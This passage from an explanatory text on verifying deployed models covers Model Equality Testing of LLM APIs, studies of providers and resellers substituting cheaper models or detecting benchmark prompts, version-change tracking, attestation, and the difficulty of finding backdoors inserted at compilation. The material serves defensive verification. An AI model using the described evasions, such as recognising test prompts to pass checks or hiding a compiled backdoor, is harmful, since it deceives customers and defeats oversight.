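1. It runs 1,000 pictures through both the original detector and the installed one, and notes the largest difference in score, δ.
2. It returns to a larger test in which the original detector missed 100 of 10,000 people.
3. It counts the people whom the original found only narrowly, with scores less than δ above the threshold. Suppose there are 20. If no score changes by more than δ, the installed detector can miss at most 120 of the 10,000.
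4. It allows for larger differences that the first test didn't reveal. By the 3/n rule, these should affect fewer than 0.3% of similar pictures, which could add about 30 more misses.

The result is a cautious estimate of about 150 misses in 10,000. If that is too many, the maker can run all 10,000 pictures on the drone's chip and count the misses directly.

### Whether a remote service uses the model it advertises

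A maker that uses a remote service can't inspect or test any of these steps separately. Suppose the drone company pays for a language model to help plan its routes. The provider could save money by running a quantised version or a smaller model instead. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also considers providers that substitute another model for only some requests, or that recognise benchmark questions and answer those with the advertised model.

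Model Equality Testing is a way to check the answers. It compares the service with a copy of the model that the tester trusts:

1. The tester sends the same prompts to both, several times each.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions where both have the same character.
3. The tester calculates M = (average match within the trusted copy's answers) + (average match within the service's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two sets).
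4. The tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates M many times, and sees how often chance alone gives a value as large.

Suppose the prompt asks for a three-letter word beginning with C. The trusted copy answers CAT, CAT and CAR, and the service answers COT, COT and CAT. Within each set, the three pairs match in 3, 2 and 2 positions, an average of 7/3. The nine pairs between the sets match in 18 positions altogether, an average of 2. So

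M = 7/3 + 7/3 − 2 × 2 ≈ 0.67

The six answers can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, and four of these give a value of at least 0.67, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the trusted copy had answered CAT all three times and the service COT all three times, one division in ten would have given a value as large, so six answers can never be strong evidence of a difference. Gao and colleagues used ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts.

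In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) at nine companies offering Meta's Llama models. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and some of them differed about as much as a different model would. The test could not show why, but possible causes include rounding, hidden watermarks and wrongly implemented settings. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

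#### Later tests of substitution

The worst results since then come from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 services that resell access to leading models without disclosing where they get it, and 187 research papers that had used them. They examined 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.82% of the time through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A maker of safety-critical products has no good reason to use such a reseller.

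Testing ordinary providers fairly is harder because honest ones also differ. For example, some add their own instructions to the prompt or discourage the model from repeating itself. *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusted a version of Gao and colleagues' test to accept such differences. With 200 requests, the adjusted test never detected a service that diverted 10% of its requests to another model.

Their own method calculates how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, allows for a shift that affects all the answers, and counts the answers that still look unusual. It detected the 10% diversion at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, and its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. But in one case it never detected that some answers came from the previous version of the same model.

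In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use simpler questions, such as asking for a random number from a list. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so 250 short answers are usually enough to detect a complete replacement, and they cost less than five US cents. But changing the settings can also make an honest service fail the test. Miao and colleagues stress that their test examines behaviour, not weights, and that a dishonest service might recognise the questions and send them to the right model.

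#### Pinned versions and repeated tests

Many providers let customers pin a version by requesting a particular release by name, so that the next one doesn't replace it automatically. Pinning is worth doing, but the provider still controls what runs under that name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected models with public weights, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two of the providers they asked replied, but neither would give details.

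Each check sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year, but only 23% of the endpoints on a large marketplace reported these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. It uses prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can then make it output the same one every time. The drone maker could probably do something similar with its own detector by keeping pictures whose scores are close to the threshold and running them through the detector after every software update.

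Even the provider may be unaware of a change. According to Chauvin and colleagues, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. A customer should therefore pin the model version, run a cheap check frequently, and repeat its full benchmark at regular intervals and whenever the check raises an alarm. It also has to decide beforehand what its product will do while engineers investigate. For a medical device, that may include asking whether the FDA has to approve the change.

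### Attested and proved answers

If the provider cooperates, it can give evidence about each answer. The simplest check is for someone else to run the model again. *DiFR* (2025) points out that with deterministic software on fixed hardware, a verifier can repeat a calculation once and look for an exact match. But in practice, providers use a mix of chips and software. The verifier also needs the weights, which the owner may want to keep secret.

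Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs, which can verify a training run, can also show which model produced an answer. These are the published costs:

| | Attested inference | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer has to trust | The chip maker and the protected hardware | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |
| Cost | Less than about 7% more time for typical requests, in 2024 tests of Nvidia's H100 chip | Several minutes per proof in 2024 |
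| Model size at that cost | Up to 70 billion weights | 13 billion weights |

Proofs have become much faster. According to Gao and colleagues, a method from 2022 needed 41 minutes to prove one answer from MobileNet, a small image classifier. But even a method 100 times faster would take about 25 seconds per picture, which is too slow for a drone that has a minute to land. For now, only attestation suits a large model in regular use, though proofs may suit occasional decisions that can wait.

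Neither method shows that the answer is good. If Anthropic's servers had used attestation in 2025, the hardware would still have signed the answers that the compiler fault spoiled, because the approved program had produced them.

### What the drone maker still can't check

The drone can calculate the hash of its model file at start-up and stay grounded if the hash is wrong. The drone maker then knows that every drone carries the file it tested. But the drone maker still can't read the chip maker's inference library if that comes only as a binary. Replacing the library with generated code would avoid this problem, but the detector might then be too slow for an emergency landing. That leaves testing on the drone's chip, which the drone maker has to repeat whenever the chip maker updates the library.

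A backdoor that appears only after compilation is the hardest fault to find. Trigger inversion, the best search method for image models, may not work on a compiled program. The maker could compile the detector with a second, independent compiler, as Wheeler did to expose Thompson's attack. Wheeler could look for an exact match, but two compiled versions of a network normally produce slightly different outputs because of rounding. The maker can only compare those outputs on images it already has, which won't contain the trigger.

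Route planning is easier to protect, because the maker doesn't have to know which model produced a route. A short program on the ground can check that the route avoids forbidden areas, that the battery will last, and that the drone can always reach one of its surveyed landing sites. If the route fails any of these checks or arrives too late, the drone doesn't take off.
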